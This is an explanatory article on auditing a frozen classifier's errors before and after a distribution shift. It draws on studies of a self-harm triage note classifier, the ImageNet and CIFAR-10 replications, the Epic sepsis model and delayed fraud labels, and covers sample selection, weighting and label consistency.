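# Auditing a Trained Model Before and After a Distribution Shift

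## What a before-and-after audit measures

A before-and-after audit compares a trained model's errors on cases from before and after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data that developers built or first tested the model on and the data it later receives. Such shifts are common. For example, hospitals replace their record systems and fraudsters change their methods, while the model keeps applying the patterns it learned in training. An audit becomes possible once someone has established the correct answers for cases from after the shift, because an auditor can then count the model's mistakes.

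For example, in *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection*, Rozova, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a classifier that reads the short notes nurses type when a patient arrives at an emergency department and flags those that describe self-harm. They trained it on 80 per cent of the Royal Melbourne Hospital's notes from 2012 to 2017 and held back the other 79,823. Then they ran it, unchanged, on 329,655 notes from 2018 to 2021. Trained annotators had labelled every note in both sets. The held-back notes are the pre-shift sample (labelled data from before the change that was not used in training), and the later notes are the post-shift sample.

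The model found 79 per cent of the self-harm cases in the older notes and 76 per cent in the newer ones. If self-harm stayed at the hospital's ten-year average of 1.4 per cent of notes, the three-point drop would mean roughly 140 more missed cases over four years. The researchers split the notes at January 2018 by calendar date, not because of any known event. When they broke the later years into quarters, the share of cases found dipped around the first half of 2020, as Covid reached Australia, and then stabilised.

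The comparison makes sense only if the model is frozen, including the parts outside its weights. *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers* (2026), a particle physics paper, defines a frozen deployment as the input features, the preprocessing, the fitted scoring function, the calibration that turns scores into probabilities, and the threshold above which the model declares a positive. In Melbourne, the preprocessing included a dictionary of 43,909 misspellings and their corrections. The dictionary lacked one nurse's "polupharmacy" (for polypharmacy, the use of several drugs), and the model gave that real self-harm case a probability of 0.0012. An auditor who updated the dictionary between the two runs would be testing a different system. Changing the threshold could also change the results, since the model missed another true case with a probability of 0.3215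 because the threshold was 0.3225.

### The quantity the audit estimates

Write *f* for the model, *X* for an input and *Y* for its true label. *P* is the distribution of cases before the change and *Q* the distribution after it. A loss function ℓ assigns each prediction a penalty. The simplest one charges 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that its average is just the error rate. The audit estimates

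$$\Delta = E_Q[\ell(f(X),Y)] - E_P[\ell(f(X),Y)]$$

where *E* means the average over the distribution in the subscript. A positive Δ means that the model does worse after the change. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, start from the same difference. Their running example is a model that predicts from demographic data whether a person has a job. It reaches 70 per cent accuracy in West Virginia, the state that supplied its training data, and 61 per cent in Maryland, so Δ is 0.09.

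The auditor can't observe *P* or *Q* directly, but has a finite sample from each and uses the average loss on that sample to estimate the corresponding term. Both terms use the same model *f*. If an engineer retrains the model between the two measurements, the difference combines the effect of the distribution shift with the effect of retraining.

Auditors can make the same comparison with other metrics, and the verdict can depend on which one they choose. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a model that looks for internal waves, which travel below the sea surface, in images from the Sentinel-1 radar satellites. Its developers rescored the same model, at the same threshold, on 11,843 scenes that reviewers had verified after the original data split. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random scene with waves scores higher than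 a random scene without them, fell slightly, from 0.993 to 0.987. Average precision, which depends on how many false alarms are among the high-scoring scenes, fell from 0.944 to 0.890. Users who have to check every alarm by hand will care about the drop in average precision.

### Classes and the error table

A class is one of the categories a classifier can assign, here "self-harm" and "other". The basic record of an audit is a confusion matrix, a table that counts cases by true class and predicted class. This one covers 100 invented triage notes:

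| | Model flags self-harm | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly self-harm | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Truly other | 8 | 72 | 80 |

True classes form the rows and predictions the columns. (Layouts differ: the textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift* has them the other way round.)

Recall is the share of a class's true members that the model assigns to it. For self-harm that is 16 of 20, or 80 per cent, and for the other class it is 72 of 80, or 90 per cent. One minus recall is the class's error rate. Medical papers usually call recall for the self-harm class sensitivity and recall for the other class specificity. Precision is the share of the notes assigned to a class that truly belong to it. The model flagged 24 notes as self-harm and 16 of them truly described it, so precision for that class is 67 per cent.

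Overall accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, here 88 of 100. It equals the average of the class recalls weighted by the class mix, which is the share of cases in each true class: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 90% = 88%. Macro-averaged recall weights each class equally, which gives 85%.

### Three kinds of shift

Researchers classify distribution shifts by what changes. Under covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes but the relationship between input and label stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and is then given cartoons. The model has never had to recognise a cartoon cat, though the correct label is still "cat".

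Under label shift, the share of each class changes while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. Influenza, for example, causes much the same symptoms all year but is far more common in some months. Label shift changes precision but not recall. Suppose the number of self-harm notes falls from the 20 in the table to 10, still out of 100, and recall for each class stays the same. The model now flags 8 true cases and 9 false ones, so precision drops from 67 to 47 per cent even though the model treats each kind of note as before. This is why Prati and de Faria (2026), in *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation*, monitor recall and specificity to distinguish a change in the class mix from a change in the model's competence.

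Concept shift is a change in the label for the same input, or in the probability of that label. For example, the everyday name for a soft drink varies across the United States, so the right label for the same can of cola varies by region. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over the years.

Each of these definitions requires something to stay constant, which is rarely quite true in practice. Cai and colleagues say that real shifts combine changes in the inputs with changes in the relationship between inputs and labels. The Melbourne researchers also ran their model at a regional hospital about 150 km from the city, where self-harm made up 1.7 per cent of notes, compared with 1.4 per cent at the city hospital. The proportion of self-harm notes differed, as in label shift, but those notes also mentioned medication more often at the regional hospital, so the inputs typical of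 the class had changed too. The annotators applied the same definitions at both hospitals, which rules out a change in labelling definitions as a cause of concept shift.

### Stress tests and drift detectors

An audit is easy to confuse with two other kinds of work on shift. One is the stress test, which comes before deployment, or at least before the shift. Developers guess how the data might change, produce altered data to match, and see where the model fails. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) ran two chest X-ray classifiers on 30 image conditions (ten types of alteration, such as blur, rotation and noise, at three strengths each). They present the panel as a controlled stress test and do not claim that a computed blur reproduces the image problems of a particular hospital. Unlike an audit, a stress test can cover shifts that nobody has encountered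 yet, but its value depends on how well the developers guessed.

A drift detector runs after deployment and raises an alarm when incoming data stop resembling the old data. It usually needs no labels. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) made an early systematic comparison in *Failing Loudly*. Their procedure condenses every input to a short list of numbers and then applies a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could come from the same distribution. They tried several ways to condense an image, and the classifier's output probabilities, one per class, worked best. This version caught 79 per cent of the simulated shifts when given 10,000 new images and 19 per cent when given 10.

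A shift can be detectable without doing any damage. In one experiment, a classifier learned 100 household objects from photographs taken between 0 and 175 degrees of rotation, and was then tested on photographs of the same objects from the other side. The detector found a clear shift, but accuracy did not fall. The detector also found a shift between the official training and test sets of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, although researchers had long treated that split as random. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which did no harm either.

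A detector measures how far apart two sets of inputs are, while Δ depends only on whether the model's mistakes change. Badea and colleagues built a case where a detector fires even though the diagnoses cannot change. Their networks condense an X-ray into a vector *h* of 1,024 numbers, and a last linear layer computes the diagnostic scores as *Wh* + *b*. They added to *h* a vector that *W* maps to zero, which left the scores the same up to rounding error. A monitor on *h* fired in all six trials, while a monitor on the scores fired in none. Both classifiers had failed the study's own minimum for accuracy on this dataset, so its figures on harm need some caution, but the algebra holds regardless of how good the classifier is.

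Field data show the same separation less clearly. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, used 239,235 chest X-rays from before and after Covid reached a Canadian hospital group. Their detector picked up the first wave after a delay, while the model's average score across 14 conditions stayed level. Scores for some conditions could still have fallen, and in the team's simulated shifts, scores for single conditions moved more than the averages did. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) reports that inputs shifted in fraud data and that the fraud rate fell from 4.32 to 3.13 per cent between the first and third test periods, with no statistically significant loss of performance. The paper also notes that stable performance alone does not rule out concept shift.

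Conversely, a small shift can do serious damage if it affects a rare class. Self-harm notes made up 1.4 per cent of the Melbourne hospital's notes. If half of them started to use slang the model cannot handle, recall for self-harm would fall from 79 per cent to about 40. Only 7 notes in 1,000 would have changed, which a detector working on the whole stream could easily miss. Rabanser and colleagues found such shifts hard to detect. When they altered a tenth of the images, their best detector still missed a third of the shifts at 10,000 samples. Concept shift can be worse, because the inputs need not change at all. If the correct label for every cat picture became "dog" overnight, no test on the pictures alone could detect the change.

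Choosing which periods to compare is also difficult. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored a model that predicts deaths in seven Toronto hospitals. They found no shift when they compared the pandemic as a whole with the years before it, but a rolling 14-day window detected a shift in April 2020. The detector also found no shift in February 2015, when two of the hospitals switched to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage. That change had a firm date and an obvious mechanism, so knowing when something changed is a reason to check for a shift but doesn't guarantee that an audit will find one.

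Detectors are useful because they take less work than an audit. *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* notes that methods that need no labels scale easily to large, changing clinical datasets, while tracking errors gives direct information about performance but takes more work. In Melbourne, the annotation took up to 20 person-hours per 1,000 notes. Where labels are slow or expensive to get, Kore and colleagues suggest running a detector first and, when it raises an alarm, auditing the model by collecting labels and measuring performance again.

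### What the auditor delivers

The audit runs the same frozen model on both samples and produces a confusion matrix for each. It then reports the difference between the two for each class, with its uncertainty. Rozova's group gave 95 per cent intervals for self-harm recall of 0.77 to 0.82 on the older notes and 0.75 to 0.77 on the newer ones, which puts the fall near the limit of what chance could produce. Some classes may have too few examples to measure a change. The satellite study had 736 scenes from new locations, but only 20 of them contained waves, and the study did not report precision or recall for that group.

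Before seeing any of these results, the auditor should fix the pre-shift reference and a tolerance, which is the largest acceptable worsening. *Information and reference requirements for auditing collider classifiers* strictly requires this, because choosing the reference after looking at the new labels changes which claim the result addresses.

Finally, an audit produces an explanation that the auditor has tried to disprove. At the regional hospital the model found 73 per cent of self-harm cases. The spelling correction was an obvious possible cause of the extra errors, because its developers had built it around Melbourne's notes. Rozova and colleagues found that after correction about 75 per cent of the distinct words at the regional hospital matched the original vocabulary. The share was about the same in the later Melbourne notes, where performance had largely held, so the spelling correction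 was probably not the cause. The weight of words such as "panadol" and "taken" did differ, which suggests that more of the regional patients had poisoned rather than injured themselves. This finding is weaker than the first, because a difference in word frequency does not show that those words caused the extra errors. Cai's group offer a more direct approach, which splits Δ into a part due to new inputs and a part due to a changed relationship between inputs and outcomes.

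A before-and-after audit describes one shift that has already happened. *Predicting Clinical Management Decisions from Referral Information*, a study that ran unchanged models on a later group of child psychiatry patients, concludes that a model's predictive performance depends on its surroundings. The same was true of the self-harm classifier. Its results at the Melbourne hospital for 2018 to 2021 were good enough for tracking trends in self-harm, but they would have been a poor guide to its performance at the regional hospital over the same years, where recall began to fall in the second half of 2020 and kept falling.

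## Choosing the pre-shift and post-shift samples

An auditor who knows that a shift has occurred still has to decide which cases to compare. A poor choice can make the model's performance appear to drop when it hasn't, or hide a real drop.

### Freezing the model

The auditor first needs the exact model that was running when the shift happened, including its input processing and decision threshold. The weights are easy to archive, since they usually sit in a few files. Input processing is harder to preserve because it often depends on lookup tables and software libraries that other teams update independently.

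A replay can confirm that the archived copy is the right one. The auditor takes a few hundred logged inputs from before the shift, runs the archived model on them and compares the new scores with the logged ones. If they differ by more than rounding error, some component has changed. Without logs, the auditor may have only a published accuracy figure for comparison. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) reran public image classifiers and found that 31 models came within half a point of their published accuracy. Matching accuracy is weaker evidence than a replay, because two versions of a model can have the same accuracy and make different mistakes.

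If the operator has updated the model since the shift, predictions logged after the update come from a different model, so the auditor has to run the old version on both samples. Running the new version on both as well will show whether the update helped, as long as its developers did not train it on cases from either sample.

### Dating the shift

The date that separates "before" from "after" should come from outside the error data, such as from a software change log, the release of a new diagnostic guideline, or the day a payment method went live. Choosing the month when the error rate jumps can make random variation look like a shift. Suppose a model's true error rate stays at 10 per cent and an auditor labels 500 cases a month for two years. The monthly error rates will vary around 10 per cent with a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, and the highest of the 24 will average about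 12.6 per cent. An auditor who dates the shift to that month will find a rise of about 2.6 points that is due only to chance.

A plain calendar date, like the January 2018 split in the Melbourne self-harm study, avoids this problem, but it doesn't tie the result to a particular event. Many changes happen gradually. If a new record system reaches a hospital's wards over six weeks, the auditor can leave those weeks out of both samples and report them separately.

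### Held-out data from the same season and source

The pre-shift sample must contain only cases that were not used to build the model, because a model is usually more accurate on its training data than on new cases. Suppose a model gets 99 per cent of its training cases right and 93 per cent of new cases from the same period. If it still gets 93 per cent right after the shift, an auditor who used training cases as the baseline will report a six-point drop.

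A milder version of this problem affects test data that developers have used repeatedly to choose between models or set a threshold. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, split the difference between two test results into three parts. Write *S* for the old sample, *S′* for the new one and *L* for the model's error rate, with *P* and *Q* as before. Then

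$$L_{S'} - L_S = (L_{S'} - L_Q) + (L_Q - L_P) + (L_P - L_S)$$

The first term is sampling error in the new sample, and the middle term is Δ. The last term, which Recht and colleagues call the adaptivity gap, is also only sampling error if the old sample is fresh. But if developers tuned the model on *S*, *L<sub>S</sub>* tends to be too low, and the difference will appear in the audit as damage from the shift. Near-duplicates cause the same problem, because a customer whose transactions appear in both the training data and the pre-shift sample makes the model look better than it is.

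Both samples should also be alike in everything except the change under study. If a fraud model meets a new payment method in November, comparing November and December with the preceding summer mixes the effect of the new method with that of Christmas shopping. The same two months of the previous year make a better baseline. The samples should also match in source and in the classes they cover. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested models on a photograph collection that shares only 113 classes with ImageNet, the 1,000-class benchmark used to train most of those models. For the baseline they used only ImageNet images from the shared classes, since accuracy on all 1,000 would have been a different quantity.

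Matching the pre-shift and post-shift samples too closely can remove the shift from the audit. This happens, for example, if a hospital has begun to admit children and the auditor matches the two samples by age.

### Several pre-shift periods

A single pre-shift period gives one error rate but doesn't show how much that rate normally varies between periods. Suppose a model's recall was 81, 77, 80, 76, 79 and 81 per cent in the six quarters before a shift, and 75 per cent in the quarter after. Recall fell six points from the last pre-shift quarter, but it is one point below the lowest of the six, and it had already moved by as much as four points between neighbouring quarters. Some of that variation is chance in the choice of cases. The rest comes from things like staff turnover and the weather, which the usual formulas for sampling error leave out.

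Developers tend to train on all the data they have, so pre-shift samples need to be planned for. If developers set aside a random part of each quarter's cases, the auditor can measure every quarter separately. It also helps to have at least one period after training ended and before the shift. Models often get slowly worse as their training data age, and held-out cases from the training years will not show this. Without such a period, the auditor may attribute this gradual decline to the shift.

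Even a gap far outside the usual range does not prove that the shift caused it, because other things may have changed in the same months. A hospital that replaces its record system may also retrain its triage nurses, or the annotators may have received new instructions. Also, if managers order the audit because of an unusually bad month, and the post-shift sample includes that month, part of the gap is due to bad luck.

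A comparison group helps with some of this. Two of the seven Toronto hospitals changed their blood test. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that over the following months recall fell by six points at those two and by five points at the others. The change in blood test would then account for only about one point of the drop, provided that recall would otherwise have changed by the same amount at all seven. The auditor can roughly check this assumption by looking at whether recall in the two groups moved together in earlier periods.

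### Random sampling and sampling by predicted class

Labelling is expensive, so the auditor usually labels a sample of the logged cases. With a simple random sample, every case has the same chance of selection and the error rates need no correction, but rare classes hardly appear. Many auditors therefore sample by predicted class, taking a fixed number of cases the model flagged and a fixed number it did not. This gives them plenty of flagged cases, but they must then weight the results.

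Take a log of 100,000 predictions, of which 2,000 say fraud. The auditor labels 500 from each side.

| Model's prediction | Cases in log | Labelled | Truly fraud | Weight | Estimated fraud in log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 2,000 | 500 | 300 | 4 | 1,200 |
| Not fraud | 98,000 | 500 | 5 | 196 | 980 |

In the labelled sample, the model caught 300 of 305 frauds, a recall of 98 per cent. But each labelled case that the model flagged as fraud represents 4 cases in the log, and each one it didn't flag represents 196. These weights are the number of cases in the log divided by the number labelled, calculated separately for each group. After weighting, the model caught an estimated 1,200 of 2,180 frauds, so its estimated recall is 55 per cent.

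The weighted figure is the right one, but it depends on only five missed frauds. If the auditor had happened to find three, the estimate would be 67 per cent; with eight, it would be 43 per cent. A random sample of 1,000 would also have given an imprecise estimate, because it would have contained only about 22 frauds, roughly 12 caught and 10 missed. Precision needs no weights here because it concerns only the flagged cases. The sample has 300 frauds among 500 flagged cases, which gives a reliable estimate of 60 per cent, whereas the random sample would have included only about 20 flagged cases.

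If recall matters most, the auditor should use more of the labels on cases marked "not fraud." Missed frauds often score just below the threshold, so it helps to split these cases by score, sample those near the threshold heavily and the rest lightly, and give each group its own weight. The weights depend only on how the auditor drew the sample, so they stay valid even if the log came from a newer version of the model, but the predictions still have to come from the frozen version.

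### How selection creates a drop

With these numbers, a change in sampling method can easily look like a drop in recall. Suppose one auditor measured recall before the shift from 500 cases on each side, without weights, and reported 98 per cent. After the shift, a colleague draws a random sample and gets about 55 per cent. Recall appears to have fallen by 43 points, though the model and the fraud may not have changed.

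Using the unweighted method both times is no safer, because it can hide a real failure. If the number of missed frauds doubles from 980 to 1,960, the auditor will find about ten of them among the 500 unflagged cases instead of five. Unweighted recall will fall only from 98 to 97 per cent, while true recall falls from 55 to 38 per cent.

Sometimes the post-shift sample has been selected for apparent errors before the auditor receives it. A bank may offer its file of customer complaints, or a hospital the cases where a doctor overruled the model. Accuracy on such a sample will be poor whether or not anything has shifted. Many of the apparent errors may not be the model's, because a wrong label makes a correct prediction look like a mistake. Selecting for mistakes therefore also selects for wrong labels. Guo's study examined this problem in image benchmarks, whose builders often keep only the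 pictures that current models get wrong. About 11 per cent of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set had a wrong label. The figure was 28 per cent among the images that one standard classifier got wrong, and 61 per cent among those that all 66 classifiers got wrong.

### The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications

The best-known disputed drop in accuracy dates from 2018 and 2019, when researchers built new test sets for two popular image benchmarks. They ran existing models on an old sample and a new one, as an auditor would, though they were trying to avoid a shift and were not auditing a deployed product. The argument over their results is mostly about how they chose the new sample.

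CIFAR-10 consists of 60,000 small pictures in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck. Its makers took them from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines had returned for some 75,000 keywords. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues drew about 2,000 new pictures from the same collection for *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018). They matched the keywords as well as the classes. The most common keyword among CIFAR-10's airplanes is "stealth_bomber", so a new test set full of airliners would not have resembled the original. One author picked candidates, following the instructions given to the original student labellers, and another filtered them. They removed near-duplicates of existing CIFAR-10 images and ran no classifier on the new pictures until the set was complete.

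All 30 models did worse on the new pictures. Two widely used families of network, VGG and ResNet, fell from about 93 per cent accuracy to about 85, and the best model fell from 97 to 93. Retuning the training settings recovered only about 0.6 points. The broader set of models in the 2019 paper had drops of 3 to 15 points. Chance cannot account for most of these drops, since a sample of 2,000 has a margin of error of only about one point at these accuracies.

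For ImageNet, Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, the original source, with upload dates close to those of the original images. They showed the photographs in grids of 48 to paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, who picked the ones that belonged to a given class. At least ten workers judged each image. The share of workers who picked an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how clearly it shows its class. The researchers also measured selection frequencies for images from the old validation set by mixing them into the grids, then chose ten new images per class to match those frequencies. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on these 10,000 new images than on the old validation set. The best model's accuracy fell from 83 to 72 per cent.

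They also built two other test sets from the same pool of photographs, with different rules for choosing among them:

| Test set | Rule for choosing images in each class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | match the old images' selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Threshold0.7 | selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
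| TopImages | the ten highest selection frequencies | 0.93 | +2.1 |

All three sets were reviewed by hand to remove wrong labels. Choosing different correctly labelled photographs from the same source therefore changed accuracy by 14 points, enough to turn a large drop into a small gain.

Recht and colleagues concluded that their new images were slightly harder than the old ones. They thought years of tuning on the old test sets were unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy, because later models would then have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. Later models gained more on the new images. On ImageNet, each extra percentage point of accuracy on the old set went with 1.1 points on the new one.

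### The reanalysis

MatchedFrequency was the version meant to equal the original in difficulty, and its average selection frequency was 0.73, slightly above the old set's 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the two sets were not actually matched in difficulty. They explain why with an analogy to coin flips. Suppose one pile of coins is rigged to always land heads, another pile is fair, and every coin is flipped ten times. A few fair coins will land heads all ten times. If you pick those to match the rigged coins, the two groups will have identical records, but the fair coins will average five heads on the next ten flips.

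Many of the Flickr candidates showed their class poorly, and with about ten workers per image, some of these got a high selection frequency by luck. The old ImageNet images had already passed a quality filter, so a high frequency for one of them was more likely to be accurate. Matching on measured frequency therefore paired good old images with somewhat worse new ones. Comparing the average frequencies could not reveal the problem, because the comparison used the same measurements as the selection.

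Engstrom and colleagues also worked through a simplified model of the process. Let *s* be an image's true selection frequency, *p*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) its distribution in the old set and *p*<sub>flickr</sub>(*s*) its distribution in the candidate pool. They assume that the pool follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with shape parameters α and β, and that the old set follows a similar curve tilted towards higher values. If *n* workers judge each image, the matched set has the distribution

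$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_1(s)+\frac{\alpha+\beta}{n+\alpha+\beta}\,p_{flickr}(s)$$

With α and β both 2 and ten workers, 71 per cent of this mixture is what the researchers wanted and 29 per cent is the unfiltered pool. Forty workers would raise the wanted share to 91 per cent, but no finite number of workers would raise it to 100.

They then measured the real images again, with 40 new workers for each. The old images averaged 85.2 per cent and the new ones 80.7. Both figures are higher than before, probably because the team screened its workers, but the new images, which had been slightly ahead, were now 4.5 points behind. There was similar evidence in the original data, where repeating the matching with five of the original workers per image instead of ten widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points.

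Finally, they estimated how the models would have done on new images with the same true selection frequencies as the old ones. Reweighting by the 40-worker readings cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Noise in those readings still left some bias, and a standard correction called the jackknife brought the drop to 4.6. A statistical model of the true frequencies brought it to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. On that last estimate, the flawed matching accounts for 8.1 of the 11.7 points, so the models got more of the new images wrong mostly because those images were harder than the researchers intended.

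The correction also weakened the argument about tuning. Before it, each point that later models gained on the old images came with 1.13 points on the new ones. After it, the figure was 1.01, with a margin of 0.09, which is no longer clearly above one. Engstrom and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining 3.6-point gap comes from bias their method still misses, because some workers are stricter than others and because the old images had passed two rounds of human judgement, years apart, while the new ones had passed only one. An auditor who matches two samples on a noisy measure, such as a single nurse's severity rating, can have the same problem. The remedy is to collect fresh ratings for the matched cases.

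### Later replies

Later work has not settled what remains of the drop. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* reports that models still lost 5 to 8 points on the new images when any valid label counted as correct, while two of the human labellers lost less than one point each. So if the new images are harder, they seem to be harder mainly for models. Taori and colleagues found the drop in every one of 78 standard models. One model with a vast amount of extra training data dropped 7.5 points, slightly less than the 8.6 that the trend predicted from its accuracy on the old set. These are raw drops, without Engstrom's correction.

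The dates of the images may also have mattered. *Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (2023) points out that all of ImageNet's images date from before 2012, while some of the new ones date from 2012 to 2014. The paper conjectures that the newer set therefore has more Instagram-style photographs, which could have lowered accuracy. Nobody has shown that they did, but an auditor should look for this sort of mismatch in dates.

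*The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) is the most sweeping reply. Many photographs show several objects, but ordinary scoring accepts only one label. Across 315 models, drops of roughly 6 to 14 points shrank to between 0 and 11 when any valid label counted as correct, and 78 models lost less than one point. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues attribute much of the original drop to the fact that about 48 per cent of images in the new set have several valid labels, compared with 16 per cent in the old set.

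Those two percentages come from different labelling efforts, though, so part of the gap between them may be an artefact. Anzaku and colleagues cite an earlier hand count of 1,000 images from each set, which put the shares at 34.4 and 30.0 per cent. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the old validation set and found several valid labels on 33.3 per cent of its images, about twice the share that Anzaku's group had used. If the old set's labels missed that many valid answers, models probably got too little credit on the old images, and the true drop is larger than the relabelled comparison suggests.

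## Obtaining true labels after the shift

An error rate compares predictions with labels, so different labels can change the error rate as easily as a change in the model's mistakes can. The last of the ImageNet replies had this problem. Auditors of deployed models face further difficulties because many of their labels come from events, such as a loan default or a diagnosis, that may arrive late, be visible for only some cases, or depend on how people responded to the model.

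### One definition and one procedure

Both samples need the same label definition. Suppose a hospital's annotators counted a note as self-harm only if it mentioned intent, and the model found 80 of 100 such notes. New guidelines then count every overdose, which adds 30 notes from the same batch, and the model had flagged 11 of them. Recall drops from 80 to 70 per cent even though the notes and predictions have not changed.

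Labels also depend on who assigns them, what the annotators can see and how they settle disagreements. Annotators who see the model's prediction may lean towards it, which makes the model look more accurate, so the auditor should hide it from them in both periods. If a program such as a language model assigns the labels, the auditor has to use the same version before and after the shift.

An auditor can check the labelling by having one team relabel a blind mixture of old and new cases. The auditor draws, say, 300 cases from each sample, taking extra from the rare class and weighting the results to correct for this. The auditor then removes the dates, the original labels and the model's output, shuffles the cases, and gives them to annotators who all follow one written definition. If the annotators overturn 4 per cent of the old labels and 12 per cent of the new ones, the original labellers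 probably worked to different standards. The auditor then recalculates recall from the fresh labels. If recall fell from 80 to 70 per cent under the original labels but only from 80 to 78 per cent under the fresh ones, most of the apparent drop came from the labelling.

Blinding is imperfect, since a note that mentions Covid reveals its date. Relabelling also can't correct for a change in the records. After the two Toronto hospitals changed their blood test, for example, their charts contained evidence that earlier ones lacked. Annotators could apply one definition perfectly and still label the same patient differently depending on which test the hospital used.

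### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and doctors often can't tell whether a patient is developing it. In 2018 Epic Systems, a company whose patient record software runs in more than half of US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's sepsis risk. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic built and tested the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an area under the ROC curve of 0.76 to 0.83, where 1 is a perfect ranking of patients.

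*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7 per cent of the stays. The area under the curve was 0.63, which is 0.13 to 0.20 below Epic's figures and not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12 per cent of those patients developed sepsis during their stay.

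University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to differences in labelling. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the US health authorities and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, because the two groups had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently.

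The cutoff for counting scores matters because the original model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 10:00 a.m., the patient's score jumps at 10:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria at 2:00 p.m. The model predicted sepsis almost four hours ahead if every score before 2:00 counts, but missed it if only scores from before the doctor acted count.

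A timing rule can make a large difference to a model's measured recall and precision. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in 2023, of which 5,433 involved sepsis. The model raised an alert at some point in 2,253 of those, a recall of 41 per cent. When the researchers required the alert and the sepsis to fall within six hours of each other, recall fell to 14.7 per cent and precision fell from 31 to 7.6 per cent. The median warning time was zero minutes.

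Even so, labelling may not explain the whole gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's, since the hospitals, patients and years also differed. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies of the model and got 0.65, but the results varied enormously between sites. Epic has since replaced the model with a second version, which each hospital system tunes on its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, with a single definition of sepsis. The old version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 across the four systems. That range is about as wide as the gap between Epic and Michigan, so changing the hospital can affect the score as much as changing the definition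 of sepsis.

The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on the same encounters. The range fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, when the team counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Scoring each prediction instead of each patient made more difference. The researchers had set the alert threshold at each system so that the model caught 60 per cent of septic patients at some point before onset. At the same thresholds, recall was between 25 and 44 per cent when they scored each prediction on whether sepsis followed within four hours.

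Exclusions also affect the result. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour of care if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan, they made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. Counting them as misses would lower recall from 60 per cent to about 42 per cent. Either figure is defensible, but an auditor who used one before a shift and the other after it would find an 18-point change caused entirely by the exclusion rule.

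### Labels that arrive late

A bank that reviews flagged card payments learns within days which were fraudulent, but it learns about the frauds its model missed only when customers dispute the charges, perhaps two months later. Suppose 1,000 frauds took place in the month after a shift and the model caught 600. An auditor who looks a month later might have labels for all 600 but for only 150 of the 400 misses, and would calculate a recall of 80 per cent instead of 60. If recall before the shift was 75 per cent, based on complete labels, the auditor would report a five-point improvement when recall had fallen by 15 points.

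Recent labels over-represent the outcomes that people can determine quickly, so the direction of the bias depends on which outcomes those are. If a laboratory rules out a disease in a day but needs weeks to confirm it, most flagged patients with a result so far will be false alarms, and precision will look too low.

Prati and de Faria simulated a stream of cases in which positives received their labels after 60 steps and negatives after 5. In one run, recall on the labelled cases was 0.859, while the true figure was 0.711. They attribute the gap to over-representation of the class with the faster labels, but that can't fully explain it, because recall uses only the positives. If the delay depends only on the class, the labelled positives are an ordinary sample of slightly older cases. In 200 runs of a similar simulation, the average bias in recall was −0.003, so much of the gap in the single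 run may be due to chance. Recall is more likely to be biased when the delay depends on whether the model caught the case, as it does at the bank.

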